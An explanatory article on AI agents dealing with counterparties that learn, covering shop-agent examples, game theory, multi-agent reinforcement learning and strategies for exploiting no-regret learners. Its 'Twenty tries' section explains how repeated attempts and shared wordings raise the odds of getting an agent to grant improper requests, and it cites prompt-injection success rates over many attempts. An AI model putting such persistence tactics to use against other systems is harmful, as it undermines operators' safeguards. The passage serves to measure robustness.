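# AI agents dealing with people and agents that learn and adapt

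## What changes when the other side learns

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation, then chooses and carries out an action, usually towards a goal set by its operator. Many agents deal repeatedly with people or other programs, for example when they answer customers, bargain, book or trade. A person or program is a counterparty if its choices affect the agent's results and the agent's choices affect it in turn. Developers mostly train and test agents against counterparties that stay the same, but in use the counterparties learn. For example, once customers find out which complaint gets a refund, an agent that had been doing well can start doing worse even though its code hasn't changed.

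Researchers in game theory, machine learning and economics have all studied this. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) reports that a lot is known about one agent learning alone, but most of those results no longer hold when two or more agents learn in the same environment.

### A shop agent and its customers

Suppose an online shop's agent handles discount requests under rules that allow a discount in some cases, such as a damaged parcel, and forbid it in others. Researchers often test agents on such work. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a simulated retailer whose agent must handle returns, exchanges and cancellations under written rules. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists rule-breaking among the realistic failures of customer-service agents. Companies have also used shop agents to serve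 real customers.

An agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, that it follows to choose actions based on what it has observed. For example, it might take $10 off if the photo shows damage, refuse if it shows none, and agree one time in five if the photo is unclear. Shops also call their written rules policies, but here the word means what the agent actually does, including its mistakes. The reward is a number that scores the result, in this case the profit on the sale. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, observes the rewards and shifts towards the actions that scored well, without being told which action is right. A best response is the policy that gets the highest reward against a given policy of the other side.

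Suppose a shop earns $30 on an item at full price and $20 with the discount. Of every hundred customers, 80 simply buy, and 20 threaten to leave without the discount and would actually do so. Refusing everyone the discount earns 80 × $30 = $2,400. Giving it to the 20 who threaten to leave adds 20 × $20 = $400, for a total of $2,800. After enough sales, a reinforcement learner will learn that giving in to threats earns more than refusing everyone.

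Then the other 80 customers hear that threats work and start to threaten as well. They would still pay full price if the agent refused, but making a threat takes only a sentence. The agent now gives a hundred discounts and earns $2,000, less than the $2,400 it would have earned by refusing everybody from the start. Its policy hasn't changed, but the same action in the same situation now has different consequences, which is called nonstationarity. If the shop retrains the agent on the new sales, the agent will learn to refuse. The bluffers will notice that bluffing no longer works and stop, and in the next batch of sales giving in will once more earn more than refusing.

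### Fixed, drifting and adaptive counterparties

The trouble in the example comes from one particular kind of counterparty, and two other kinds are easy to confuse with it.

A fixed counterparty follows the same policy throughout, though the agent may not know what that policy is. If 20% of customers always walk out when refused, the agent can learn that rate by counting. A fixed counterparty can still be unpredictable, like a customer who flips a coin over every purchase. More data helps against fixed counterparties, and an agent's policy that tested well will keep doing well.

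A drifting counterparty changes for reasons unrelated to what the agent does. For example, fewer customers walk out before Christmas, and more do during a rival's sale. The agent has to measure again because its knowledge becomes outdated.

An adaptive counterparty changes because of what the agent has done, so it would have behaved differently if the agent had acted differently. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) formalize this idea in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. In their model, a player's loss in each round can depend on every action the player has taken so far. If it depends only on the current action, they call the adversary "oblivious", which covers both the fixed and the drifting customer. If earlier actions matter too, the adversary is adaptive, and it has a memory of length m if only the last m earlier actions matter. A customer who reacts to the agent's previous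 answer has a memory of one. A customer who never comes back after a rude first reply, however polite the agent is later, has unlimited memory.

People can adapt to a prediction without trying to game it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictions that alter what they predict, uses driving routes as an example. Drivers who follow a forecast of a clear road can fill that road. The survey also covers deliberate gaming, such as borrowers rearranging their finances to suit a credit-scoring model.

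A shop usually cannot tell drift from adaptation by looking at its own records. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, point out that ordinary drift detectors signal that the data have changed but cannot tell whether the deployed model caused the change. For some of the incoming cases, they therefore replace the model's decision with a preset pattern, so that one group gets a "yes" and another a "no". After a set number of cases they swap the groups, and they check whether cases of a given kind become more common when they get the favourable answer. A shop could do the same by alternating lenient and strict weeks for one type of request. On artificial data, the method found the effect more often when each phase lasted longer. With short phases and weak feedback it mostly missed the effect, and it raised false alarms in up to 20%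 of runs. It also requires the shop to knowingly give some customers the wrong answer for part of the time.

### Four speeds of adaptation

Counterparties can adapt within a single conversation. A customer whose request the agent has refused may rephrase it, add a detail or mention a manager. A language model on the customer's side can do the same through in-context learning, in which it adjusts to what it has read so far without any change to its weights (the numbers set by training). The simulated shoppers of Yao and colleagues adapt only in this way. Each is a language model that receives an instruction and the conversation so far, and nothing carries over to the next trial.

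Memory lets adaptation carry over from one conversation to the next. People remember what worked, a shopping program can keep notes, and the shop's agent can keep a file on the customer, so either side may be better prepared for the second conversation than for the first.

Retraining changes a system from one version to the next. Gower-Winter and colleagues mention fraud, spam and malware, where attackers change their methods to get past a detector and its operators must keep retraining it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies institutions that repeatedly fit their next model to data that the last one helped to produce. Retraining can settle at a "stable" model, which is the best one for the data it gives rise to. This may not be the "optimal" model, which does best after people have reacted to it. In the discount example, refusing everyone is the better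 of the two policies after customers have reacted ($2,400 against $2,000). But it isn't stable, because customers stop bluffing when everyone is refused, and giving in then looks worth $2,800. A shop that retrains on last month's sales will therefore switch back to giving in each time it tries refusing everyone.

Finally, a whole population can adapt by sharing what works. One customer finds wording that works and posts it, and thousands of others can use it without having to search for it. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) observes that different groups learn about a decision rule and adjust to it at different rates, so behaviour may keep shifting long after the rule has stopped changing. Little change in the first month is therefore weak evidence that customers have finished reacting.

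### Twenty tries

An agent that refuses 95% of improper requests sounds fairly safe. Suppose a customer tries 20 times, and suppose each try has the same 5% chance of success whatever happened on the earlier ones. The chance that the agent refuses all 20 is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, about 36%. So the agent yields at least once with probability

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Fourteen tries are enough to pass one half. No learning has entered yet, only persistence.

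Suppose a customer finds a wording that gets past the agent 80% of the time, and other customers start using it. Anyone who tries it twice has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. If one improper request in ten uses the wording and the rest still succeed 5% of the time, the agent's overall failure rate rises from 5% to 12.5%. If half of them use it, the rate is 42.5%. The original 5% was measured correctly and the agent has not changed since, but customers now send a different mix of requests.

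The 64% figure assumes that the tries are independent, and memory or learning on either side breaks that assumption. Suppose an agent's answer depends only on the wording, so that 5% of wordings always work and the rest never do. A customer who repeats one randomly chosen sentence 20 times has a 5% chance of succeeding, while one who draws a fresh wording each time still has a 64% chance. The probability falls if the agent remembers earlier refusals and grows stricter, and rises if the customer learns from each refusal. For example, if the customer's chance of success climbs by one percentage point per try, from 5% on the first to 24% on the twentieth, the probability of at least one success is about 96%.

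Repeated attacks on real models tend to succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Independent attempts would give about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for the newer Claude Opus 5, which rise from 0.2% for one attempt to 2.0% within 15, where independence would give roughly 3%.

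The most likely reason is that the average combines easy and hard cases. Extra tries add little when success is already nearly certain or nearly impossible. The same mixture appears in the simulated retail customer service tasks of Yao and colleagues. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded in about 61% of single trials, and in eight out of eight trials about 25% of the time. If every task had carried the same 61% chance of success, eight successes in a row would have happened only 2% of the time. The trials of each task were independent by design, so the tasks must have differed in difficulty. A single-try average is therefore a poor guide to repeated dealings, even before either side learns anything.

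### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Much of the theory, and many of the experiments, use one small game in place of a shop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) tells the usual story of two suspects in separate cells, each of whom can stay silent or confess. A trading version works as well. A shop agent and a regular buyer deal every week. The buyer can report damage honestly or exaggerate it, and the agent can settle claims promptly or stall. The honest and prompt moves are "cooperate", the other two are "defect". With one common set of numbers the payoffs (agent first, buyer second) are:

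| | Buyer cooperates | Buyer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation payoff (T = 5), and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff (S = 0). Two cooperators each get the reward (R = 3), and two defectors each get the punishment (P = 1). "Reward" here means only this one payoff, which is narrower than its meaning in reinforcement learning. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. Whatever the other side does, a player gets more by defecting (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have gotten by both cooperating.

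The best move is to defect if the game is played only once, but repeated play lets each side reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for doing this, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won the computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held for the repeated game. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, while constant cooperation earns 30.

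Tit-for-tat can be classed as either fixed or adaptive. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call it a stationary strategy because its rule never changes. Under the definition used by Arora and colleagues, it is adaptive with a memory of one, because each move depends on the other player's previous move. Both descriptions are right, but the second matters more to an agent playing against tit-for-tat, because the agent's own moves determine how it responds.

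Hernandez-Leal and colleagues also use the game to show how a good policy can stop working. An opponent defects at random three quarters of the time. The learner finds that it should always defect, which with the numbers above earns an average of 2 per round, against 0.75 for cooperating. The opponent then switches to tit-for-tat. Constant defection now earns 1 per round and steady cooperation would earn 3, but the learner will have trouble discovering this because the opponent keeps defecting as long as the learner does. If the learner tries cooperating for a single round, it gets 0, because the opponent is still copying its last defection. The opponent cooperates only in the next round, so a learner that judges each action by its immediate payoff will conclude that it shouldn't cooperate.

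Studies use different payoffs, which can change which strategy does best. In a single round, only the order of the four payoffs matters. For repeated play, many researchers also require R to be at least the average of T and S, so that taking turns at exploiting each other does not beat steady cooperation. Many matrices meet both conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game of swapping caps whose payoffs can be 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose that after every round there is a 60% chance of another. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation in the cap game earns 5 points on average, and alternating between defection and cooperation earns about 4.7. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation earns 7.5 and alternating earns 7.8. The best response changes even though the opponent and the horizon stay the same. Readers therefore need both matrices to compare cooperation rates or average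 scores from two experiments.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on agents and adaptive counterparties comes from several kinds of work, which differ in what they can settle. Theorems are exact, but no real shop meets their assumptions. Researchers who design algorithms can show that steering another learner is possible, generally in small games where they chose both players. Simulations allow very long histories, but among programs that may not behave like people. Laboratory experiments use real people, for about an hour and for modest stakes. Public contests attract many determined attackers, who are good at finding weaknesses but are not typical customers. Field observations involve real customers and real money but seldom have a comparison group, so causes are hard to establish. Benchmarks are inexpensive to run and repeatable, largely because the counterparty keeps no memory between runs.

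## Theory of learning among other learners

Most reinforcement learning theory starts from a single-agent model, the Markov decision process. The world is in one of several states, the agent picks an action, and fixed probabilities determine the reward and the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The Markov game extends this model to several agents.

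### The Markov game

*Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) lists five parts of a Markov game: a set of agents, a set of states, the possible combinations of the agents' actions, a reward function for each agent, and a transition function T. All agents act at the same time. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agents' combination of actions.

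For example, the shop agent and the regular buyer deal every week, and their account is either in good standing or in dispute. When the account is in good standing and the agent settles a claim promptly, it stays in good standing with probability 95% if the buyer reported the damage honestly and 50% if the buyer exaggerated. These probabilities are part of T and never change.

But the agent doesn't choose the buyer's move. What it experiences after settling promptly is an average over the buyer's possible moves, weighted by the buyer's current policy. If a₁ is the agent's action, a₂ the buyer's action and π₂ the buyer's policy, the transition rule that the agent faces is

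T₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) × T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over all a₂.

While the buyer is honest 90% of the time, a prompt settlement keeps the account in good standing with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 90.5%. If the buyer learns that exaggerating pays and is then honest only 60% of the time, the probability falls to 77%. T is unchanged, but T₁ has changed. The agent's expected reward also changes, because it is the same kind of average.

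This matters for proofs that a learning algorithm works. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with one number for each state and action, which estimates the total reward to come, with later rewards counting for less. After each step it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions b available there. The step size α sets how far the entry moves, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to the correct values. The proof assumes that r and s′ always come from the same distribution. When the buyer is learning, that distribution changes, so the table mixes samples from different distributions. Shrinking α then makes things worse, because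 the table adapts ever more slowly to what the buyer is doing now. Q-learning may still do well, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

Some adaptive counterparties still fit the single-agent model. Tit-for-tat reacts to the agent's previous move, so a developer can make that move part of the state. Tit-for-tat's reply is then fixed for each state, and Q-learning's guarantee applies again. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and γ = 0.9, an agent that has just defected gets a discounted total of 0 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 + … = 27 if it cooperates from now on, and 10 if it keeps defecting. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe the same construction for any opponent that applies a fixed rule to a limited number of recent moves. The construction fails once the opponent changes its rule. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of rounds the rule covers, since two players with two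 actions each have over a million possible histories of ten rounds.

### Why old data goes stale

Many algorithms store past experience and train on it repeatedly, because new interactions are slow or costly to collect. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and a next state, which came from T₁ as it was when the record was made. Suppose the shop has 1,000 records of prompt settlements from when the buyer was honest 90% of the time, and 200 from after the buyer's honesty fell to 60%. Averaging all 1,200 gives a chance of staying in good standing of about 88%, but the current chance is 77%. The shop could delete the old records, but then it would have only 200 to learn from. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues report this trade-off from work on bandit problems (repeated choices among options with unknown rewards), where keeping fewer observations makes estimates noisier and keeping more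 makes them out of date.

An agent can also miss a change because it has stopped trying the action that would reveal it. Suppose it tried prompt settlement, got poor results and gave it up. If the buyer later becomes more honest, the agent collects no new records that would show this. One algorithm in the survey, R-MAX#, returns to situations it hasn't visited recently, even though this means taking some actions that currently look bad.

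### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is a simple game that shows what can go wrong when both players learn. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses a point to player 2 if they differ. If either player favours heads or tails, the other can exploit it, so both should choose between them with equal probability. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others.

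Let player 1 show heads with probability ½ + a and player 2 with probability ½ + b. Player 1's expected payoff is then 4ab and player 2's is −4ab. Suppose both are naive learners, so each improves its own payoff while treating the other as fixed. They use gradient ascent, in which a player changes its policy by the step size times the slope of its payoff. The slope is 4b for player 1 and −4a for player 2. With a step size of 0.05, the updates are

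a′ = a + 0.2b

b′ = b − 0.2a

Each player improves against the policy the other has just used, player 1 by 0.8b² points a round and player 2 by 0.8a². But they move at the same time, so neither meets the policy it prepared for. Squaring the two updates and adding them gives

a′² + b′² = 1.04 (a² + b²)

because the terms containing ab cancel. The squared distance from equilibrium therefore grows by 4% at every step, from any starting point except the equilibrium itself. Play circles the equilibrium about once every 32 steps and spirals outward. If player 1 starts at 60% heads and player 2 at 50%, the distance grows from 0.1 to about 0.5 in 82 steps. That is as far as a or b can go, since a probability can't exceed 1. By then, a player at the wrong point of the circle shows the same side nearly every time, and an opponent who notices can win almost a point a round. Yet a developer who tested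 each new version of player 1 against player 2's previous policy would have recorded an improvement at every step.

Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. With a step size of 0.005, the squared distance still grows by 0.04% a step. If the players take turns instead, each responding to the other's newest policy, they stop spiralling outward but keep circling.

### Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem

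Gradient ascent is not alone in failing to settle down in some games. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no rule in a large class settles down in every game. They call these rules "uncoupled" because a player's adjustments may depend on the player's own payoffs and on what everyone is currently doing, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Most commercial dealings are like this, since a shop can see what its customers do but not what a refund is worth to them.

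Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled learning rule is guaranteed to reach the Nash equilibrium in every game that has only one. They model learning as smooth change in continuous time, and they count a rule as successful only if it firmly returns play to the equilibrium after any small disturbance. They don't assume that players are rational or try to improve their payoffs.

One of their two examples has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the basic game's equilibrium, every player chooses each action half the time. Player 1's equilibrium probabilities depend on player 3's payoffs, because they have to leave player 3 indifferent between its two actions. If player 3 earned about 1.08 instead of 1 for one of the two ways of differing from player 1, player 1 would play one of its actions 52%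 of the time in equilibrium.

Now suppose player 1 is at 52% and the others are at 50%. In the changed game this is the equilibrium, so a rule that converges must leave player 1 where it is. In the basic game player 1 has the same payoffs and sees the same behaviour, so an uncoupled rule must leave it there as well, although it should return to 50%. The same argument works for every probability close to 50% and for all three players. None of them corrects its own deviation, and Hart and Mas-Colell show that some small disturbances must then grow. (In mathematical terms, the matrix of first derivatives at the equilibrium has a diagonal of zeros. Its eigenvalues add up to zero, so they can't all have negative real parts, as stability requires.)

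Despite the theorem, some uncoupled rules converge in particular families of games, including two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A player who knows that a game is zero-sum can work out the other side's payoffs from its own. Matching pennies is zero-sum, so it is not an instance of the theorem, and other uncoupled rules reach its equilibrium. Uncoupled rules can also reach a correlated equilibrium, in which players coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do with a traffic light, and none gains by ignoring it. Some of these rules work by limiting regret, which is how much better a player could have done in hindsight.

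Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can find an equilibrium without knowing each other's payoffs, provided the game has one in which nobody randomizes. But *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that, in games with many players and two actions each, the number of rounds that any rule that doesn't use other players' payoffs needs to get close to equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players.

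Researchers have also tried rules that keep extra internal variables, for instance to anticipate changes in payoffs. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) finds that for any equilibrium in which players randomize, some such rule can stabilize it, but that each of these rules fails in some other game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives an example of two four-player games with the same payoff matrices and the same equilibrium, where an anticipating rule can reach the equilibrium in one game but not in the other. A developer who has seen a learning rule settle in one market therefore can't assume that it will settle in another.

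### Five responses to a changing opponent

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning algorithms by how they deal with opponents that change. Their five categories are ignore, forget, respond to target opponents, learn opponent models, and theory of mind. Later categories make more elaborate assumptions about the opponent but don't necessarily perform better.

Some learning algorithms treat the opponent as fixed, even though the opponent may also be learning. In fictitious play, a player counts the opponent's past moves and plays a best response to their frequencies. The player therefore adapts slowly when the opponent changes. Suppose player 2 in matching pennies has shown 700 heads and 300 tails, and then switches permanently to tails. Player 1, who wins when the pennies match, will keep showing heads and losing for about 400 rounds, until the counts are level.

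Forgetting gives recent observations more weight. If player 1 counted only the last 100 rounds, it would recover in about 29 rounds, though its estimates would be noisier. Other algorithms in this category change how fast they learn. WoLF-PHC ("win or learn fast", with policy hill-climbing) makes small adjustments when its current policy does better than its average policy, and larger ones when it does worse. Researchers have proved that two copies of a related algorithm converge when they play each other in two-player, two-action games. WoLF-PHC has no convergence guarantee when the other side uses a different method, and forgetting algorithms can take a long time to converge.

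Some algorithms are designed for a particular kind of opponent, called the target opponent. Minimax-Q, for example, is designed for an opponent that tries to make the agent do as badly as possible, so it learns the policy with the best worst-case result. In matching pennies, that policy is to choose heads or tails with equal probability. No opponent can exploit this policy, but it doesn't exploit a predictable opponent either. Against a player who shows heads 70% of the time, it averages zero points a round, while an agent that wins by matching would average 0.4 by always showing heads.

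Other algorithms learn a model of the opponent and plan against it. MDP-CL acts at random for a set number of rounds, builds a model of the opponent's behaviour, and computes the best policy against that model. It then builds a second model from newer observations. If the two models differ by more than a threshold, it discards both and starts again. The opponent has to stay the same while MDP-CL builds a model, so the method can't learn to deal with a customer who changes tactics in every conversation. BPR+, a related method, saves its old models, so it can react faster if the opponent goes back to an earlier strategy.

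Theory-of-mind algorithms assume that the opponent is also modelling the agent. They start from a simple policy, compute a best response to it, then a best response to that response, and so on. The interactive POMDP does this for agents that can't see the full state and have to reason about what the others believe. With M models of the opponent at each level and ℓ levels of reasoning, it requires solving roughly M^ℓ planning problems. Ten models and three levels give about a thousand problems, each of which is already hard.

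### Centralized critics and pools of past policies

A developer who controls all the agents during training can also use centralized training with decentralized execution. Many reinforcement learners consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how good the situation or action is. The critic is needed only in training, so it can use information that the actor won't have later. In the version set out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), each agent's critic learns a value Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ) from the full state and the actions of all n agents, while each actor chooses its action using only its own observation.

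The critic helps because it removes the averaging over π₂. Given the state and everyone's actions, the next state follows T, which doesn't change. In the shop example, the critic would learn separate values for settling with an honest buyer and with an exaggerating one, and both would remain useful when the buyer's honesty changed. Part of the problem remains, because the value of a situation also depends on how the others will act later, and their policies may still change. The number of action combinations also grows quickly with the number of agents, reaching almost 10 million for ten agents with five actions each. Above all, the developer needs everyone's data to train the critic. A developer can collect it from a team of warehouse robots, but a shop can't train on its customers' private information.

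Another remedy is to save copies of past policies and train the agent against ones drawn at random from this pool. The pool stays fixed between additions, so the agent faces varied opponents that don't learn in response to it. In matching pennies, an agent trained only against a player who shows heads 80% of the time will learn to always show heads, and will then lose to anyone who shows tails. If the pool also contains a player who shows heads 20% of the time, always showing heads wins 0.6 points a round against one and loses 0.6 against the other, so it gains nothing on average. The agent needs more training to meet all these opponents, and the pool contains only behaviour that has already come up, so it won't prepare a shop agent for a trick that customers haven't invented yet.

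### Independent learners often do well anyway

Agents that ignore each other's learning often still do well in cooperative tasks. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, trained teams of units in the strategy game StarCraft II to beat the game's built-in opponent. They used independent PPO (proximal policy optimization), in which each agent's critic receives only that agent's own observations, and compared it with published results for MAPPO, a version of PPO whose critic receives the full state. On a hard map called "corridor", the independent learners had a median win rate of 80% and MAPPO had 0%. On another hard map the figures were 60% and 9%, while on two easy maps both methods won nearly every game.

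PPO uses a technique called clipping to limit how far a single update can change the policy. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed clipping, the agents performed poorly on all six maps tested, and lowering the learning rate did not make up for removing it. They suggest that clipping blocks the updates that would do the most damage when teammates are changing. Their agents weren't fully independent, since they shared network weights. The opposing side was a fixed program, so the only other learners were teammates with the same goal.

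Learning alongside changing teammates can be an advantage. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) reports that agents trained with independent PPO also worked well with teammates they had not trained with, probably because changing teammates keep an agent from relying on arbitrary habits that only its training partners share. Deliberately rotating the teammates' policies gave similar results but took three times as long. Rewards varied a lot between episodes, so small differences are hard to judge.

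*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) tested independent and central Q-learning in a game in which two predators chase two prey on a grid. The central learner kept one table for all 25 combinations of its two agents' actions. It did worse than independent learning both as predator and as prey, and its predators coordinated no more than independent ones. Its one advantage was on the small grid when the agents had unlimited stamina, where its predators caught faster prey 42% sooner if both acted on the best joint action. On the larger grid, the agents had never tried most of the best joint actions, and which method won depended on how the program broke ties between equally valued actions. A predator could also catch prey alone, so the game didn't require teamwork.

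In other tasks, agents that learn independently do much worse. *CoRe-MARL* (2026) describes agents that redistribute resources across a network. MAPPO finished training with an average reward of −5.68, and independent PPO with −17.81. In *Quantum Frog* (2026), two agents have to cross traffic together. With one car, both got across in 75% of games with MAPPO and 43% with independent learners. With six cars, the rates were 17% and 6%. The independent learners in *Quantum Frog* used a different basic algorithm, deep Q-learning, so part of the gap may not be due to the critic.

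According to *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), studies using purely cooperative benchmarks have generally found that centralized training gives a modest but reliable gain. In the paper's own games, which mix cooperation with competition, whether centralized or independent training works better depends on the game. One proposed explanation is that independent learners gradually discover that they benefit from returning favours, and that centralized training disrupts this process.

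Good results on a benchmark also don't prove that the agents solved a hard coordination problem. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined policies trained with independent PPO and MAPPO in 37 cooperative scenarios. Only 43% required memory for a high score. In many of the rest, an agent could do well by reacting to its current observation, without working out what its teammates knew or had been doing. Success in those scenarios is weak evidence that independent learning would work where agents have to keep track of each other.

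### When ignoring the problem is harmless

Single-agent methods are enough if the other agents aren't learning, or if they react by a fixed rule, as tit-for-tat does, and the learning agent's state includes whatever that rule depends on.

Ignoring other agents' learning is also harmless if that learning doesn't change which action is best. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting is the best move no matter how the other player's habits change. Similarly, if a refund costs a shop less than handling a complaint, the shop can pay every small claim, even if customers have become more inclined to exaggerate. With enough false claims, though, checking them would become worthwhile.

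Learning is also easier among teammates with the same reward. When one of them improves its policy given the others' current policies, the team's expected reward rises, whereas in matching pennies each player's gain is the other's loss. Teammates can still interfere with each other by changing at the same time, or get stuck with a poor convention, but they have no reason to exploit one another's weaknesses.

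Slow change that the agent doesn't cause is also harmless, as long as the shop retrains the agent often enough to keep up. But if customers are reacting to the agent, frequent retraining may only keep a cycle going, as in the discount example.

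## Theory of exploiting a learner

A player who knows that the other side is learning can choose moves to influence what it learns, as well as for their immediate gain. Theorists model this as an optimizer, who plans ahead, playing against a learner, who follows a learning algorithm. The optimizer might be a buyer probing a shop's agent, or a shop whose customers are finding out what they can get away with. How much the optimizer can gain depends largely on what the learner's algorithm guarantees, and most of these guarantees limit the learner's regret.

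### Regret and swap regret

A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the best single action against the moves its opponent actually made. Suppose the opponent shows heads 600 times and tails 400 times in 1,000 rounds of matching pennies, and the player wins a point for each match and loses one for each mismatch. Always showing heads would have put the player 200 points ahead. If it finished 150 points ahead, its regret is 50.

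An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the other side does. Total regret can still grow, but more slowly than the number of rounds. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues note in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) that efficient algorithms keep total regret to the order of √(n log k) over n rounds with k actions. Playing four times as many rounds doubles this bound, so the bound on average regret per round halves.

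Swap regret is a stricter test. It takes each action separately, looks only at the rounds in which the learner played it, and replaces it there with whatever would have done best in those rounds. If r(i) is what action i would have earned in a given round and j is the action the learner played in that round, then, summing over all rounds,

regret = the largest value of Σ [r(i) − r(j)] over all fixed actions i

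swap regret = the largest value of Σ [r(π(j)) − r(j)] over all rules π

where π assigns a replacement to every action. Replacing everything with the same action is one such rule, so swap regret is never smaller than regret. It can be much larger. A shop agent might do as well overall as if it had always offered a voucher, and yet have refused refunds in exactly the cases where a refund would have been better.

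### The Stackelberg value

The Stackelberg value is the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, when the other side then plays its best response. For example, suppose a shop checks some of its refund claims. Each check costs the shop $4 and always exposes an exaggerated claim. A customer who exaggerates gains $10 at the shop's expense if the shop doesn't check, and loses privileges worth $10 if it does. An honest customer neither gains nor loses anything.

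If the shop checks a share p of all claims, exaggerating earns the customer 10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p dollars on average. At p = 50% this is zero, so the customer is indifferent. The definition of Stackelberg value breaks ties in favour of the player who commits, so the customer is assumed not to exaggerate. Checking half the claims costs the shop $2 per claim, and no other commitment is cheaper, so its Stackelberg value is −$2. If the shop couldn't commit, customers would exaggerate 40% of the time in the Nash equilibrium, and the shop would lose $4 per claim whether it checked or not.

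Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that an optimizer facing any no-regret learner can get an average payoff as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value, if the game is long enough. The optimizer doesn't need to announce its commitment, because it can play the same mixed strategy in every round and the learner will work out the best response from experience.

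If the shop checks 50% of claims, honesty and exaggeration earn the customer the same amount on average, so the customer could exaggerate every time without any regret. To break this tie, the proof has the shop check 55% of claims. Exaggerating then loses the customer an average of $1 per claim, so the customer's regret is $1 per exaggerated claim. If the customer's algorithm guarantees a regret of at most $200 over 10,000 claims, at most 200 of them are exaggerated. Each of these costs the shop $4.50 more than an honest claim would, so its average loss per claim is at most $2.20 + $0.09 = $2.29. In longer games, the shop can check closer to 50% of claims.

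In the general proof, the optimizer mixes its Stackelberg strategy with a little of another strategy that makes the desired reply strictly best for the learner. Such a strategy exists if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that no mix of the learner's other actions does at least as well against every action of the optimizer.

The guarantee is weak in short games. Regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so over 100 claims the same algorithm might have a regret of $20. That allows 20 exaggerated claims, and the shop's average loss could be as high as $3.10.

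### Three cases in which the optimizer can get no more

Deng and colleagues proved that in three cases an optimizer gains nothing by varying its moves over time, except for an amount per round that shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer.

In a constant-sum game, the two payoffs always add up to the same number, so whatever the optimizer gains, the learner loses. A no-regret learner earns about as much as its best fixed action would have, and that action holds the optimizer to its Stackelberg value or less, whatever mix of actions the optimizer plays. The optimizer therefore can't earn much more than its Stackelberg value against such a learner.

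The optimizer also can't do better if the learner has only two actions, A and B, such as being honest and exaggerating. The possible swaps are then to replace A with B, B with A, or both at once. The gain from doing both is the sum of the gains from each, so a learner with little regret also has little swap regret.

In any game, an optimizer can get little more than its Stackelberg value against a learner with low swap regret. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Because the learner has low swap regret, its action in each group was nearly the best reply to the optimizer's average mix in those rounds. The optimizer could therefore have done about as well by committing to that mix, and no commitment gives it more than the Stackelberg value.

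### A game in which the optimizer gets more

With three actions and an ordinary no-regret learner, the optimizer can do better, as Deng and colleagues show with a small game. In the table, the optimizer chooses the row and its payoff comes first. The learner's payoff for Left against Top is 0.1 here, but any small positive number would work.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
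| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

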